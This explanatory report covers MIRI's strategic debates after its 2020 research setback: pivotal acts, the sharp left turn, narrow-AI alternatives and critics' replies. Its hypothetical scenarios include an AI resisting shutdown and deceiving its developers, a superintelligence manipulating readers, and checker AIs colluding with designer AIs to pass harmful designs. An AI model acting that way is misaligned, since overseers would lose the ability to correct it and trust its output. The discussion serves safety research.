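# The alternatives MIRI weighed after its alignment research failed in 2020

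## What was MIRI trying to build, and what failed in 2020?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit, long based in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of AI systems smarter than people. Its best-known members are Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded it in 2000, and Nate Soares, who was its executive director in 2020. In December 2020, MIRI announced that its main research effort had largely failed and that its leaders were looking for other plans. The four most important alternatives Yudkowsky and Soares have discussed are handing the research to AI systems, learning to read the inner workings of trained networks, running models of human brains on computers, and raising the intelligence of living people. They judged that none of the four would be enough to produce an AI that could safely end the danger. Their verdicts range from flat rejection to the view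 that the work is worth doing but will come too late.

The danger concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can learn and reason across domains about as well as humans or better. MIRI's field is alignment, which means making an AI reliably pursue what its builders intend, even when it is more capable than they are. According to the *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024), Yudkowsky and his co-founders, Brian and Sabine Atkins, first wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. It spent roughly 2006 to 2012 building communities interested in existential risk, took up mathematical research in 2013, and in 2017 moved its main effort to a more engineering-heavy programme, which failed in 2020.

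### The least capable system that would do

MIRI (2017) explained its research strategy in a fundraising appeal that December. MIRI started from a good long-run future and worked backward, asking how each step would most likely have come about. It reasoned that humanity needs a stable period to think before settling its long-run future. That period can't begin during what MIRI calls the acute risk period, when some group could build an AGI that kills everyone. Ending the acute risk period takes a powerful technology, and MIRI expected AGI to arrive before any other technology that could do it. The most likely path to a good future therefore involved an AGI that automates a fairly small set of science and engineering tasks, enough to end the danger. MIRI called the least capable AGI that could do this, and that its builders could trust to do only this, "minimal aligned AGI".

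The chain depends heavily on which technology is expected to arrive first. If brain emulation or some other technology came before AGI, the chain would not have to pass through AGI. MIRI conceded in a footnote that there were other paths to good outcomes, which it considered less probable but likely enough to deserve some of the world's resources.

The decisive step is called a pivotal act, which means an action large enough to stop anyone else from destroying the world with unaligned AGI. Yudkowsky's original definition was broader and covered any action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* points out that Yudkowsky immediately describes the term as guarded in his entry on it, because people will want to stretch it to cover work that is merely helpful. For example, a tool that speeds up mathematics helps alignment research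 a little but does not reduce the danger.

Some people dispute the goal. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* agrees that humanity should make a large change of course, but objects to getting the whole change from a single person, institution or AI system. The paper argues that an institution willing to make such a change alone harms everyone around it, and that these harms could outweigh the benefit or prevent the institution from acting. Anyone persuaded by this has less reason to demand that one system or technology do the entire job.

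In *Minimality principle*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued for building the least capable system because the first AGI project will work in conditions where a slightly more powerful AI is slightly more dangerous. The first AGI should therefore carry out the least dangerous plan that stops the next AGIs from destroying the world six months later. He judged a plan's danger by the thinking it requires from the AGI, so the least dangerous plan may contain more steps that look risky in the ordinary sense than another plan does. The principle also applies to the AGI's internal design. If it is dangerous for an AGI to ask how it could reach a goal using strategies from every possible domain, the builders might want a design that searches within one domain for most purposes, searches across all domains only rarely and with their permission, and lets them check the results before it proceeds.

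MIRI's Rob Bensinger and the note *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* tried to correct two misunderstandings of the 2017 account. Some readers took "minimal aligned" to mean "minimally aligned", as if developers could skimp on safety provided that they kept the system weak. MIRI meant that developers should over-engineer the system for safety and also keep its capabilities to the minimum, and that a good plan should fail safely if the system turns out much smarter than intended. A reply under the note applies this to the tempting shortcut of running an imperfect design at a scale too small for its flaws to show. According to the reply, a project that has to rely on this shortcut with its first AGI is "probably in a really bad state". A better design would never search for solutions its builders don't want, rather than search for them and fail only because its hardware is limited.

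The chain of steps described what MIRI would be least surprised to see in a world where things went well. The other misunderstanding was to read it as MIRI's own plan. MIRI wanted to understand the problem well enough that whoever developed an AGI could choose a design that people can align, and it was not trying to develop one itself. Its formal purposes were broader, though. *What is MIRI currently doing?* (Roko, 2024) quotes a tax filing that includes, "as necessary", implementing a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane and stable goals.

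### Why MIRI wanted new foundations

Gradient descent is the procedure that trains nearly all modern AI systems. A program measures how far a neural network's output is from the desired output, calculates which small change to each of the network's numerical settings would reduce the error, makes those changes, and repeats this a vast number of times. The resulting network can perform very well without anyone having written down, or even knowing, how it works.

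MIRI thought this would be inadequate for an AGI. In its 2017 account, it called for a "white-boxed" understanding, in which developers know what problem each part of the system is working on and how the parts interact. MIRI compared this to secure software, where engineers should be able to explain simply why a program has no unforeseen holes. It also expected that aligning most kinds of AGI after the fact would require delays of several years, so developers had to choose their approach early.

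In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) added a worry drawn from evolution. Natural selection pushed genomes very hard towards a single criterion, reproduction, but it produced brains that pursue other things that only correlated with reproduction in the past, which is why people use birth control and eat ice cream. A company that reaches AGI through huge amounts of gradient descent might likewise get a system that pursues something other than what the training rewarded. Soares did not present this analogy from a single case as a proof. He admitted that he could not carefully define "optimization" or "aiming", and he took that as evidence of how little anyone understood the problem.

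### Two programmes

MIRI had two research programs with the same motive, and accounts of MIRI often treat them as one. The older, agent foundations, is mathematical research on reasoning, decision and agency, and goes back to an agenda that MIRI published in 2014. MIRI's researchers tried to find out what good reasoning means for a real AI, which is part of the world, is smaller than the world, and has to reason about itself. Standard models instead treat an agent as outside its environment, interacting with it through fixed inputs and outputs. The research produced new theories of rational choice, as well as logical induction, a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

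The work aimed at what Soares called "deconfusion", becoming able to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense, rather than at a blueprint for a safe machine. His example was infinity, which a student today can reason about more clearly than the best mathematicians of 1700 could, because later mathematicians supplied the concepts. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reports uneven progress, which Soares scored from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"). Work on logical uncertainty and related questions got a 5 in both 2015 and 2016. Error tolerance got a 1 in both years, and value specification, which concerns how to state what an AI should want, got a 1 and then a 2. These two low-scoring areas are closer than logical uncertainty to the practical work of aligning a particular system.

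The second programme is usually called the 2017 research directions. In the spring of that year, senior staff concluded that AGI might come sooner than they had thought, partly because AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, had beaten top players without any new conceptual breakthrough. MIRI began exploratory work that it would keep private. Soares later traced the ideas to himself, Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein, who had started on a forerunner around 2015. The researchers mainly searched for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization", meaning a general-purpose method that would scale across many problems as gradient descent does, and that people could understand and align from the start. They also tried to build parts of an AI's thinking that people could follow as thinking, without returning to the hand-written rules of early AI, and ran software experiments on deeper alignment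 problems than anyone had put into a computer before. They wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language that has similarities to mathematical logic.

Soares described the new research as close in style to agent foundations, and said that people who were not excited by logical induction would probably not be excited by it either. But agent foundations needed a rare sort of mathematician, while the new research could make use of good engineers, so it could grow. MIRI's spending rose from about $1.9 million in 2017 to slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, though the 2020 figure includes the cost of moving staff during the pandemic. Soares wrote that the new methods would not be sorting cat pictures any time soon, and guessed that most outsiders would see no practical interest in them. He was still hopeful, and reported that "none of us expect this research to die soon".

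Almost nobody outside MIRI knows what the work contained, because in 2018 MIRI made most of its research private by default. Soares argued that explaining half-formed ideas takes time, that researchers think more freely when they don't have to worry about where an idea may lead, and that insights into alignment might also help others build more powerful AI. He said a discovery might resemble interval arithmetic, which makes a calculation's errors visible but speeds nothing up, or probability theory, which turned out to be central to the discovery of machine learning. MIRI could not tell in advance which it would be. Soares expected the policy to make it harder for MIRI to recruit, get outside criticism and raise money. It also means that outsiders have only MIRI's word that the programme failed, and cannot tell whether another team with the same idea would have done better.

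### The December 2020 update

At the end of 2019, MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's strategy update (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". He meant only that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left in the project to keep their main efforts there. He did not claim that the idea was impossible, and he did not know whether the failure came from MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the domain, or flaws in the underlying theory. Soares and many others at MIRI still had some hope in the theory. Some staff stayed on to try to rescue the work, while others moved to different experiments or left.

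Slow progress was part of the reason. Soares argued that alignment research has to succeed before AGI arrives, so a line of work that is too slow to do so is worth giving up even if it would eventually succeed. MIRI's later verdicts on emulation and human enhancement depend largely on the same test.

After their own favoured project failed, MIRI's leaders remained "quite pessimistic" about most of the alignment proposals they had seen, and said their next directions would probably not resemble those popular elsewhere. In the update, they raised three possibilities, which were not mutually exclusive: to house a more varied set of research approaches, to commit to an entirely new approach if they found one during a period of exploration, or to reuse insights from the 2017 directions in another form in later plans.

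Work on agent foundations continued after the announcement. The same update describes new public research in the area, including Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a way to model agency without assuming a fixed boundary between agent and world. It also includes Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when all the hypotheses under consideration may be wrong. MIRI kept the agent foundations team the same size afterwards and did not try to expand it.

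### What the search left behind

By its own account, MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for more promising plans, supporting both older programmes on a smaller scale, talking with other people working on the risk, and writing up its leaders' background views. This work produced no new flagship programme. Its results appeared as online essays and as debates with outside researchers, released as the *MIRI 2021 Conversations*. In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way out "through hard work alone". His *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* followed in 2022, as did Soares's essay on the "sharp left turn", his name for a point at which an AI's capabilities generalise widely but its alignment does not. In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities.

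MIRI never issued a formal list of the routes it had considered and rejected. In its 2020 update, it did not say which proposals its leaders were pessimistic about. The closest thing to such a list is a paper from the same year by Evan Hubinger, then a MIRI researcher, who compared eleven proposals for using existing machine learning to build safe advanced AI. For each proposal, he asked whether the training goal was right, whether the trained system would actually pursue it, and whether the method could compete with less careful ones. The paper was one researcher's analysis, and it did not cover brain emulation or human enhancement. For the leaders' verdicts on the four routes, this report has to rely on remarks that Yudkowsky and Soares made in different years, to different people, and sometimes in passing.

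Those two did not speak for everyone at MIRI. Their colleague Lisa Thiergart recorded her disagreement with the turn to policy in the 2024 update itself. She thought research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term, and she wanted more empirical work aimed at government advisers and decision-makers in the AI companies. According to another note in the update, staff differed in how much hope they had for technical alignment research, and Yudkowsky and Soares believe humanity should not attempt the problem at its present level of ability. They think it should first enhance human cognition, for example by uploading people to computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people who result.

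## What did an alternative have to achieve?

Yudkowsky and Soares's arguments in 2021 and 2022 imply three requirements for a new plan, though they never published a checklist. A plan had to yield enough power to end the acute risk period. Its builders had to be able to trust the system at that level of power. They also had to finish before somebody else built an unaligned AGI.

Meeting one of these conditions makes the others harder to meet. In September 2021, Yudkowsky told a group of invited researchers that people can safely use an AI too weak to fool them for plenty of things, such as generating pictures of cats, but not for anything that would save the world. His example of a powerful enough system was an AGI that designs complete machines at the scale of molecules. People could not check such designs by looking at them, so they would need another reason to trust the AGI before using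 its output. Finding that reason would take time, and he expected to have very little.

Soares thought it silly to seek provable guarantees of safety, and was happy to call an AGI "safe" if it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. In keeping with MIRI's 2017 strategy, he wanted the first AGI only to end the danger, not to work out what is good for humanity. But he thought nobody knew how to aim an AGI at anything at all. Yudkowsky's usual illustration is an AI that must put two strawberries, identical down to the cell, on a plate and then do nothing else. Copying the cells takes great capability. Getting strawberries rather than something else shows that the builders can direct the system, and stopping afterward suggests that it is corrigible, meaning that it lets its operators correct it and shut it down.

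### Three months or two years

In 2021, Yudkowsky estimated that after one group reached AGI, somebody else would build one and kill everyone "3 months or 2 years later". He based this not on a calculation but on a scenario in which DeepMind gets there first and, if nobody steals the code at once, another company follows in about a year. That company might also hold back, as he could imagine Anthropic doing. But after two years the technology starts to reach Facebook's AI laboratory, hobbyists, and intelligence agencies that steal from one another. He expected the AGI to become more capable with more computing power, so any owner could scale it up to a lethal level, and a fourth might do so even if the first three held back.

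How long the first developer of AGI has before its rivals catch up depends largely on secrecy. If a laboratory publishes its work until the last months before AGI, its rivals already have almost everything they need and can finish in about three months. A developer that keeps the technology from spreading might get about two years, though Yudkowsky thought that alignment would take a miracle even then. He wanted DeepMind to let researchers work in small closed groups without publishing, and without losing pay or promotion as a result.

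One researcher asked why a handful of coordinated projects couldn't build an aligned AGI and use it to stop everyone else. Yudkowsky answered that the projects could not align anything powerful enough in the time they had, and that their agreement would not bind outsiders. Another participant said this sounded like a failure of coordination by humanity as a whole. Yudkowsky agreed that a sufficiently united world could shut down progress in computing, but he was sure the actual world would not, so he called the problem technical. He later added that some leaders at DeepMind and Anthropic seemed to him like people who would rather coordinate than destroy the world, but he was pessimistic about what would happen once the technology spread beyond them.

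The next year, Soares took a similar view of alliances in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022). He thought an alliance between developers would relieve some of the time pressure, and he supported attempts to form one. But its members would still have to use their cooperation to end the danger before outsiders ended the world, and their leaders would have to be able to tell good plans from bad ones. He agreed that good enough global coordination would avert the danger, but he thought the world was nowhere near it.

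Some of this pessimism comes from a view of how governments behave. In a September 2021 debate with Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, Yudkowsky said the most cooperation anyone could hope for was what the Americans and Soviets had done to avoid nuclear war, including setting up a direct line between their leaders. He thought it more likely than not that any given government would prepare for AGI no better than governments had prepared for pandemics before 2020. Ngo objected that Yudkowsky was picking the pessimistic interpretations. Many countries had responded to COVID-19 with lockdowns of unprecedented severity, which Yudkowsky admitted he had not foreseen.

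The time available to a plan is the number of years until somebody first builds AGI, plus the first builder's lead over the next. A plan that needs five years after the first AGI has enough time if the lead is ten years, but not if it is two. Which plans are feasible therefore depends heavily on the length of the lead, and Yudkowsky supported his figure for it with a plausible story rather than data on how quickly rivals catch up.

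### The sharp left turn

Soares expected most plans to produce systems that couldn't be trusted, because a system that looked aligned during development would stop being aligned when it became powerful. To explain why, he imagined a team called OpenMind that trains AI systems in many video games and simulated worlds to pursue a goal described in English. The team also trains them to let certain characters remove them from a game, as practice for accepting shutdown, and not to strip-mine the landscape in *Minecraft*, as practice for having little impact. The systems learn to answer moral questions as well as any others, and the team concludes that alignment was easy.

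In the sharp left turn that Soares described, one system starts to work well in domains far outside its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, until it can threaten the whole world more or less alone. Its skill at reasoning carries over to these domains, but its willingness to accept shutdown doesn't, so it begins to resist being turned off and deceives the team when that is useful. Soares did not mean that the AI has to rewrite its own code, since people became far more capable than other animals without being able to redesign their brains.

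Soares thought the difference arose because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, and a simple logical structure lies behind those lessons. He compared this structure to a well that a system slides into once it gets near enough. The structure does not determine which goals the system will pursue, and he saw no similar well that would pull them towards those of its builders. Better reasoning also undermines the safety training, since a system can achieve most goals more easily if it keeps running.

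Yudkowsky had made much the same argument in 2021. Suppose developers taught an early AGI that two plus two makes five in a few unusual situations, and later made the system far more capable. It would very likely work out that the answer is four, because the rules that make it good at the rest of arithmetic imply this. He expected training against manipulation to fail in the same way. Developers can only train away manipulation they recognise, and if an output kills them, they cannot correct it.

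The main evidence for all this is human evolution, including the example of birth control that Soares had used in 2018. In 2022 he put more weight on the order of events. Hunger and sexual desire led apes to reproduce long before any ape could have understood genetic fitness, and their descendants did not start to eat and mate for the sake of fitness once they understood it. Soares also used this history to argue for a sudden jump in capability. People now fly much faster and higher than other animals and carry far more cargo, and they reached the moon without many generations of selection for rocket engineering.

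Much of what people can do is stored in culture and textbooks, so that jump did not come mainly from changes in genes. Soares expected an AGI to gain much of its ability in a similar way, outside training. A researcher who replied to him sketched how this might happen. Gradient descent adjusts the network, which then thinks and learns for a billion subjective seconds (more than thirty years) before the next adjustment. The turn could take place during that interval. If so, developers can't rely on each step of training to make the system both a little more capable and a little better behaved. Soares thought that people who relied on this were assuming the hard problem away.

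### Plans that attack the problem and plans that avoid it

In his July 2022 essay, Soares sorted the field's research plans by whether their success would help anyone aim a system that had gone through the sharp left turn. He wrote most of the essay as conversations with imaginary versions of other researchers. He warned that he was probably misunderstanding them, and he did not get comments from most of them before he published.

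Soares counted John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions as a real attack on the alignment problem, though he did not believe its key hypothesis. Wentworth, an alignment researcher, suspects that useful concepts have a common format that depends more on the world than on the mind using them. If so, someone who mastered the format could find a given concept inside an alien mind and perhaps make the mind pursue it. Soares gave Eric Drexler's proposal for AI services, in which people use a set of separate narrow systems to end the danger, as an example of a plan that tries to avoid the problem. He expected that such systems would either be too weak or have one part that raised the whole problem again, and that less careful developers would reach powerful AI first.

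In Soares's dialogue, the imaginary Wentworth admits that he now works mostly on describing human values. The real Wentworth replied that he had never spent much time on that. He was studying how trained systems come to represent abstractions, which is close to the work Soares had praised. Soares had reported that hardly anyone was spending much time on natural abstractions, so by his own standard he was somewhat too pessimistic about the field.

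He counted about three lines of MIRI-supported research that addressed part of the problem. Research on natural abstractions might help if it succeeded wildly, and so might sufficiently ambitious interpretability, the study of what a trained network represents and computes internally. Two other approaches could add a little safety if somebody else solved the main problem. At least nine assumed the problem away or tried to avoid it, including political agreement between developers and the genetic enhancement of children's intelligence. Even the MIRI-supported work, which he liked, was too slow. At the pace of the previous decade, he expected it to take a century to produce enough understanding.

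Soares complained that so few people were trying to solve the problem, though he thought it good that some were trying to avoid it and was not telling people to stop working on the other plans. He considered alignment a normal scientific problem, roughly as difficult as others humanity has overcome. He said that if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred fairly independent plans like Wentworth's, he would start to think the odds were favourable, even though he expected each plan to fail. In a made-up example where each plan has a 2% chance of working and the plans are fully independent, five plans give slightly less than a 10% chance that at least one works, and a hundred give about 87%.

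### The case for gradual change

This way of sorting research is useful only if the turn is likely. Within days of Soares's first essay on the turn, Paul Christiano, who then led the Alignment Research Center, published *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a response to Yudkowsky's closely related case for doom. Christiano agreed that AI could go from having a large impact to transforming the world within years, and possibly months. He also agreed that companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, and that developers have to get alignment right on the first attempt that matters. But he thought Yudkowsky often went from this last point to the much stronger claim that nobody can learn anything useful from experiments and failures beforehand.

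Christiano's main reason was that capability will arrive in stages. Developers constantly train AI systems to do impressive things, which selects against any system that hides what it can do. Before an AI can design molecular machines, other AIs will have done something slightly less impressive. Developers can also keep training as systems become more intelligent, so no method has to preserve good behaviour through one drastic leap from weak systems to strong ones. He also thought researchers could study deception in advance, including AIs that act aligned to fool their programmers.

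Christiano preferred to compare training with animal breeding rather than natural selection, because breeders choose the traits they want. If people were bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, he expected they would quite likely have both traits across the current range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly people ran the breeding carefully, it might keep working far beyond present human ability. He thought it would plausibly break down eventually, but by then people would have had a long time to use what they had bred.

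These arguments answer the arithmetic example well, in which developers train a weak system and then scale it up without training it again. They are less effective against gains that come from outside training. Continuous correction works only if the gains between corrections are small enough for people to notice and handle, and Soares denied that they would be. Christiano rejected Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting sharp gains. In the discussion under Soares's July essay, Christiano told Wentworth that he did not yet see the sharp left turn as a bottleneck. He would be more inclined to agree if researchers had examined many plausible approaches, found that they failed, and then proposed the turn to explain what the failures had in common.

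Christiano also disputed the condition about power. He thought aligned AI systems could reduce the danger without any single action being pivotal, by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the risk convincingly, and using up opportunities that an unaligned AI could have exploited to grow explosively. If he is right, a plan can be worth pursuing even if it could never end the acute risk period by itself.

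Ngo also doubted the lesson that MIRI's leaders drew from human evolution. Human and chimpanzee brains are very similar, and the two lineages separated fairly recently, so he thought it unlikely that the underlying algorithms of thought had changed much. He preferred explanations of human success that do not need such a change. Soares had heard a related objection, that people got their advantage from culture and that nothing already embedded in human culture could surpass them in the same way. He chose not to argue the point further, and said only that disbelief in the hard problem is a sure way to avoid tackling it, which does not answer the objection.

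Quintin Pope makes a more sweeping criticism in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. If general features of optimisation make a sharp turn almost certain, and the human turn would have been almost impossible without them, then the human case is very strong evidence for those features. Pope thinks the human turn had causes that are almost entirely absent from AI development. If those causes would have produced it anyway, the human case is no evidence either way. A reader of Soares's essay had already suggested culture as one such cause. Animals pass very little of what they learn to their young through their genes, so culture removed a bottleneck that a trained network may never have had.

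The birth control example has problems too. Modern people do not pursue genetic fitness, but they still tell stories, make friends and enjoy food, as their ancestors did. Another reply to Soares pointed out that behaviour in the ancestral environment is a fairly good guide to behaviour now, and that AI developers, unlike evolution, get to choose the training environment. The human case therefore contains some success as well as failure, though this does not show that an AGI's goals would carry over well enough to be safe.

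Rohin Shah, who now leads AGI safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind, accepted part of Soares's complaint. He replied that the plans he considers mostly do not deal with a sharp left turn, because he thinks one is unlikely and works on the situations he expects. He cared whether he was wrong about this, but had found it hard to understand why Soares and Yudkowsky were so confident. In 2019 he had thought that gradual progress would probably let researchers correct AI systems as problems appeared. In a December 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he still expected to see problems coming, and thought researchers could already make progress on interpretability and on overseeing superhuman systems. He also acknowledged some risk that AIs' good behaviour would not continue once they became able to take over.

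### Would the evidence come in time?

During the 2021 debate, Soares suggested that one of the main disagreements was whether there would be a "longish regime of pre-scary cognition", a period when people could study AI that was not yet dangerous and learn enough to align its successors. Ngo wanted to know what Yudkowsky's theory of intelligent agents had correctly predicted in advance. Yudkowsky replied that its predictions mostly look like common sense, for example that people want some things more than others and look for ways around rules that get in their way. He said there were only two major cases of general intelligence to learn from, natural selection and human beings, and people had already seen how both turned out. Ngo thought having so few cases made successful predictions more important, because people easily overrate a theory that fits what they already know.

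Yudkowsky's own record gave Ngo another reason for caution. Yudkowsky had once argued at length about AI systems that improve themselves, but deep learning then produced powerful systems by using much more computation, without self-improvement. Yudkowsky maintained that his argument had been correct about self-improvement and that something else had happened first. Ngo replied that a correct argument can still mislead people about the future if it leaves out the most important factor, and that another surprise of this kind could come before AGI.

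Soares wrote in 2022 that sceptics would probably remain sceptical until it was too late, because people had already seen most of the early evidence he expected. He called this an inconvenient property of his view. He also said that he would not count a language model's skill with moral questions as a sign that alignment is easy, since a system can learn the right answers without being motivated by them. When GPT-4 later showed a good understanding of human values, some critics argued that MIRI should revise its view anyway.

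Soares said that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so could AI systems that passed certain levels of capability without a turn. He could not say what those levels were, and only hoped to recognize them when he saw them, so nobody can check later whether AI has passed them. A superintelligence that never took the turn would also convince him, but he admitted that this would come too late to affect what he worked on.

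Soares is right that good behaviour in weak systems proves little if systems that will later turn behave the same, while weak, as those that never will. But this removes a reason for optimism without making the turn more likely. The case for the turn depends on a disputed reading of one species' history and on an argument about how minds generalise. Ngo gave Soares's view a probability of perhaps 20%, while Yudkowsky put the chance of being saved by a favourable surprise below 10%, largely because people were so unprepared to take advantage of one. Ngo's figure justifies far more work on systems that might take the turn, but not dismissing a plan only because it would fail if the turn happened.

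## Could a narrow AI do enough to end the danger?

Soares's sharp left turn threatens people only if a system becomes good at many things, including things its developers never trained it to do. A narrow AI, which is good at one kind of task and poor at the rest, might never become that general. If a narrow AI could end the acute risk period, nobody would have to align a general one first. MIRI had been looking for the least dangerous sufficient plan since 2017, but in *AGI Ruin* (2022) Yudkowsky claimed that there are no "pivotal weak acts", meaning that even the least dangerous sufficient plan needs a dangerous AI.

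A weak pivotal act would have to meet three conditions. The AI must be "passively safe", which means too weak to do serious harm even if nobody has aligned it. The act must prevent every other group from destroying the world with an AGI a year later. It must also be something people can't do today without the AI. Yudkowsky's example of an act that fails was having GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, post scientifically literate arguments on Twitter to improve public debate. He thought this would be a fine thing to do, but that Facebook's AI laboratory would still destroy the world six months later.

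### The argument, premise by premise

Yudkowsky began from the premise that other developers do not want to be stopped and are about as capable as the people who want to stop them. If those people could find a way to do it without an AI's help, they could use it now. He concluded that an AI would have to contribute something that people could not have worked out for themselves.

Yudkowsky's next premise is that if a plan works because the AI knows things its operators don't, the operators can't use their own knowledge to predict everything the plan will do. He thought that an AI whose actions people fully understand in advance must be much weaker than people in that domain, because nobody could be sure of seeing through every trick of a hostile person as clever as themselves.

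If both premises hold, any act strong enough to stop a determined rival depends on AI outputs that people can't check. The operators couldn't rely on inspection to trust the AI, so they would have to align it first. Yudkowsky compared a running AGI of this kind to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its safeguards keep working.

People can sometimes check an answer that they could not have found themselves. It can take years to find the two prime factors of a very large number, but anyone with a computer can multiply them together to confirm them. Yudkowsky granted a similar case in his 2021 debate with Ngo. He imagined aliens who would hand over an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. People might be able to get such a proof from a "shallow" AI, which would learn a huge number of proof patterns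 by practising against itself and search through them very deeply, without understanding mathematics as abstractly as people do. A simple program could then check the proof. Yudkowsky was not sure this would work, but he said that if anyone found a pivotal act that consisted only of proving theorems, it would immediately become the obvious line of research.

His second premise is therefore a claim about which outputs could save the world. It rests mainly on his and others' failure to find one that people could check. That failure is some evidence, but they have published little of their search.

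The first premise also has a gap. People understand how to do many things that they can't do quickly enough or on a large enough scale. For example, an AI could help by searching all of the world's important software for security holes, which takes a lot of labour but no ideas beyond human ability. Several of Yudkowsky's critics think that enough help like this could make the world much safer.

### Why people cannot check a nanosystem

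The molecular machines in Yudkowsky's usual example are called nanosystems. His argument that they are feasible relied on *Nanosystems*, a 1992 book in which the engineer Eric Drexler calculated what such machines could do at a minimum. Yudkowsky thought the case for them was even stronger than the case for superintelligence. The chemist Richard Smalley argued publicly with Drexler over whether such machines could work at all.

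The AI's output might be a set of DNA sequences. Each sequence is a string written in a four-letter alphabet that specifies a protein, which folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. In Yudkowsky's example, the proteins would build tiny factories, which would build the finished machines from further instructions. Someone checking the design couldn't see any of this by reading the letters. They would have to work out how each protein folds, how all the parts behave together, and what the machines do once they leave the laboratory.

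People may be able to read a design and still not understand what it does. Yudkowsky compared this to showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in the thirteenth century. They wouldn't learn why the air comes out cold however long they studied the drawings, because the machine depends on physical laws they don't know.

A participant in Yudkowsky's September 2021 discussion suggested that people could check the AI's arguments for a design instead of the design itself. Yudkowsky replied that an untrustworthy superintelligence could write arguments that convinced people of falsehoods, or manipulate its readers in ways they would not understand even if someone explained them. People would need a reason to trust the AI before they could safely read its arguments.

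When engineers can't fully predict how a design will behave, they normally test it. Testing the parts of a nanosystem would remove some of the uncertainty. But nobody can rehearse the whole act a thousand times, partly because the rest of the world would notice the first failure. The AI's skill and good behaviour would both have to carry over from safe practice to a situation it had never been in.

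### What "melt all GPUs" was meant to show

Yudkowsky's frequent example of a pivotal act was to "melt all GPUs" or "burn all GPUs" (graphics processing units, the chips used to train and run most large AI systems). He pictured molecular machines doing this, and offered the example as a measure of how powerful the AI would have to be. He thought that asking how a proposal would help to align such a system exposed the flaws in many clever-sounding alignment proposals. The proposed system was either too weak to do the job or strong enough that the proposal no longer made it safe.

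He did not want anyone to carry it out. The machines would have to find chips all over the world without hurting people or damaging anything people depend on, and he thought it would be needlessly hard to align an AI for that. He described the example as a "mild overestimate" of the power needed. He used it because every pivotal act he knew of was outside the Overton window, the range of policies considered respectable to discuss. Because he did not mean to carry this one out, he could use it to discuss the level of power and still reassure anyone who was shocked.

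Yudkowsky said he had an easier act in mind than his example, but he did not say publicly what it was. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the weakest AI that could end the danger is nearly as powerful as the one his example would require or far weaker, and his case against narrow AI depends on which is true.

Some readers doubted that the example would count as pivotal, because countries could rebuild the chip factories and would treat the team responsible as an enemy. One reader concluded that any real pivotal act would require the team to become a world government backed by AGI. Yudkowsky told another questioner that machines able to melt every GPU could probably melt other things too, or credibly threaten to. But he said he did not see how anyone would realistically get into that position, even with alignment solved. The closest he came was imagining Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind,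 setting up a closed team or making an emergency pact with Singapore. The questioner thought larger governments would be very tempted to seize the AGI from such a small state.

These political problems make it harder to keep the AI narrow. If the team has to hold off governments after the act, it needs either powerful allies or an AI that can do more than engineering.

### Candidates between a proof and a nanosystem

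Another participant in the September 2021 discussion wanted to use AI only on well-specified problems. Developers would restrict the system's abilities in each application. Trainers would approve an action only if they understood why it was good, and would reject anything strange even if it scored well. The participant accepted that this would fail with a superintelligence, but hoped it would give people time to study early AGIs. Yudkowsky answered with his remark about pictures of cats, to make the point that an AI this limited can't save the world.

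Someone then proposed to build nanosystems "the hard way". Engineers would work as they would have without AI, except that they would automate the steps they knew how to check. They could use each automated step to help with the next. This proposal contradicts Yudkowsky's second premise, because a very powerful result could come from many pieces of work that people had checked one at a time.

Yudkowsky's reply was mostly about time. He expected that a rival taking an easier approach would end the world before the careful project could complete the equivalent of fifty years of ordinary research. He also thought that training a fast system to imitate a slow, checked procedure would always introduce errors. The objection about errors applies regardless of how much time there is, but the fifty-year figure is only a guess. If AI speeds up the checkable steps enough, people might be able to get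 a result that is both powerful and checkable.

Drexler, whose calculations Yudkowsky used, made a more general case against building one powerful agent. He denied that very capable work requires a single general system. He argued in 2019 that AI research is itself a collection of tasks that separate AI systems can gradually take over. People could then get general ability from a growing set of AI services, one of which would develop new services. Each service would do a limited job with limited resources. One system might propose several designs, and others with different training might look for flaws, to help people check the designs and choose among them. Drexler accepted that somebody could still build a dangerous agent, but he expected people to have strong AI services to help them deal with it.

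Soares had counted using one AI to check another's designs among the plans that try to avoid the hard problem. Yudkowsky also worried that if the designer and the checker were both intelligent enough, the checker could let a harmful design through in return for a share of the gains, even if their secret goals differed. This deal would require the AIs to verify each other's commitments, which Yudkowsky thought human-level minds could not do. His objection therefore does not rule out checkers at or below human level, though these might miss flaws in a superhuman design.

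Bensinger suggested that an AGI could build whole brain emulations, computer models of particular people's brains detailed enough to think as those people do. Thousands of fast copies of the best thinkers could then monitor AI projects everywhere and intervene before anything dangerous happened. He thought this would do less damage than destroying property on a large scale. Others doubted that a limited AI could do the neuroscience, or pointed out that computers able to run such copies could probably also run superhuman AI. Someone else suggested that a limited AGI could build scanning machines, which researchers would test on small pieces of tissue and then on increasingly complex animals.

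| Candidate | What it would achieve | What thinking it needs | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
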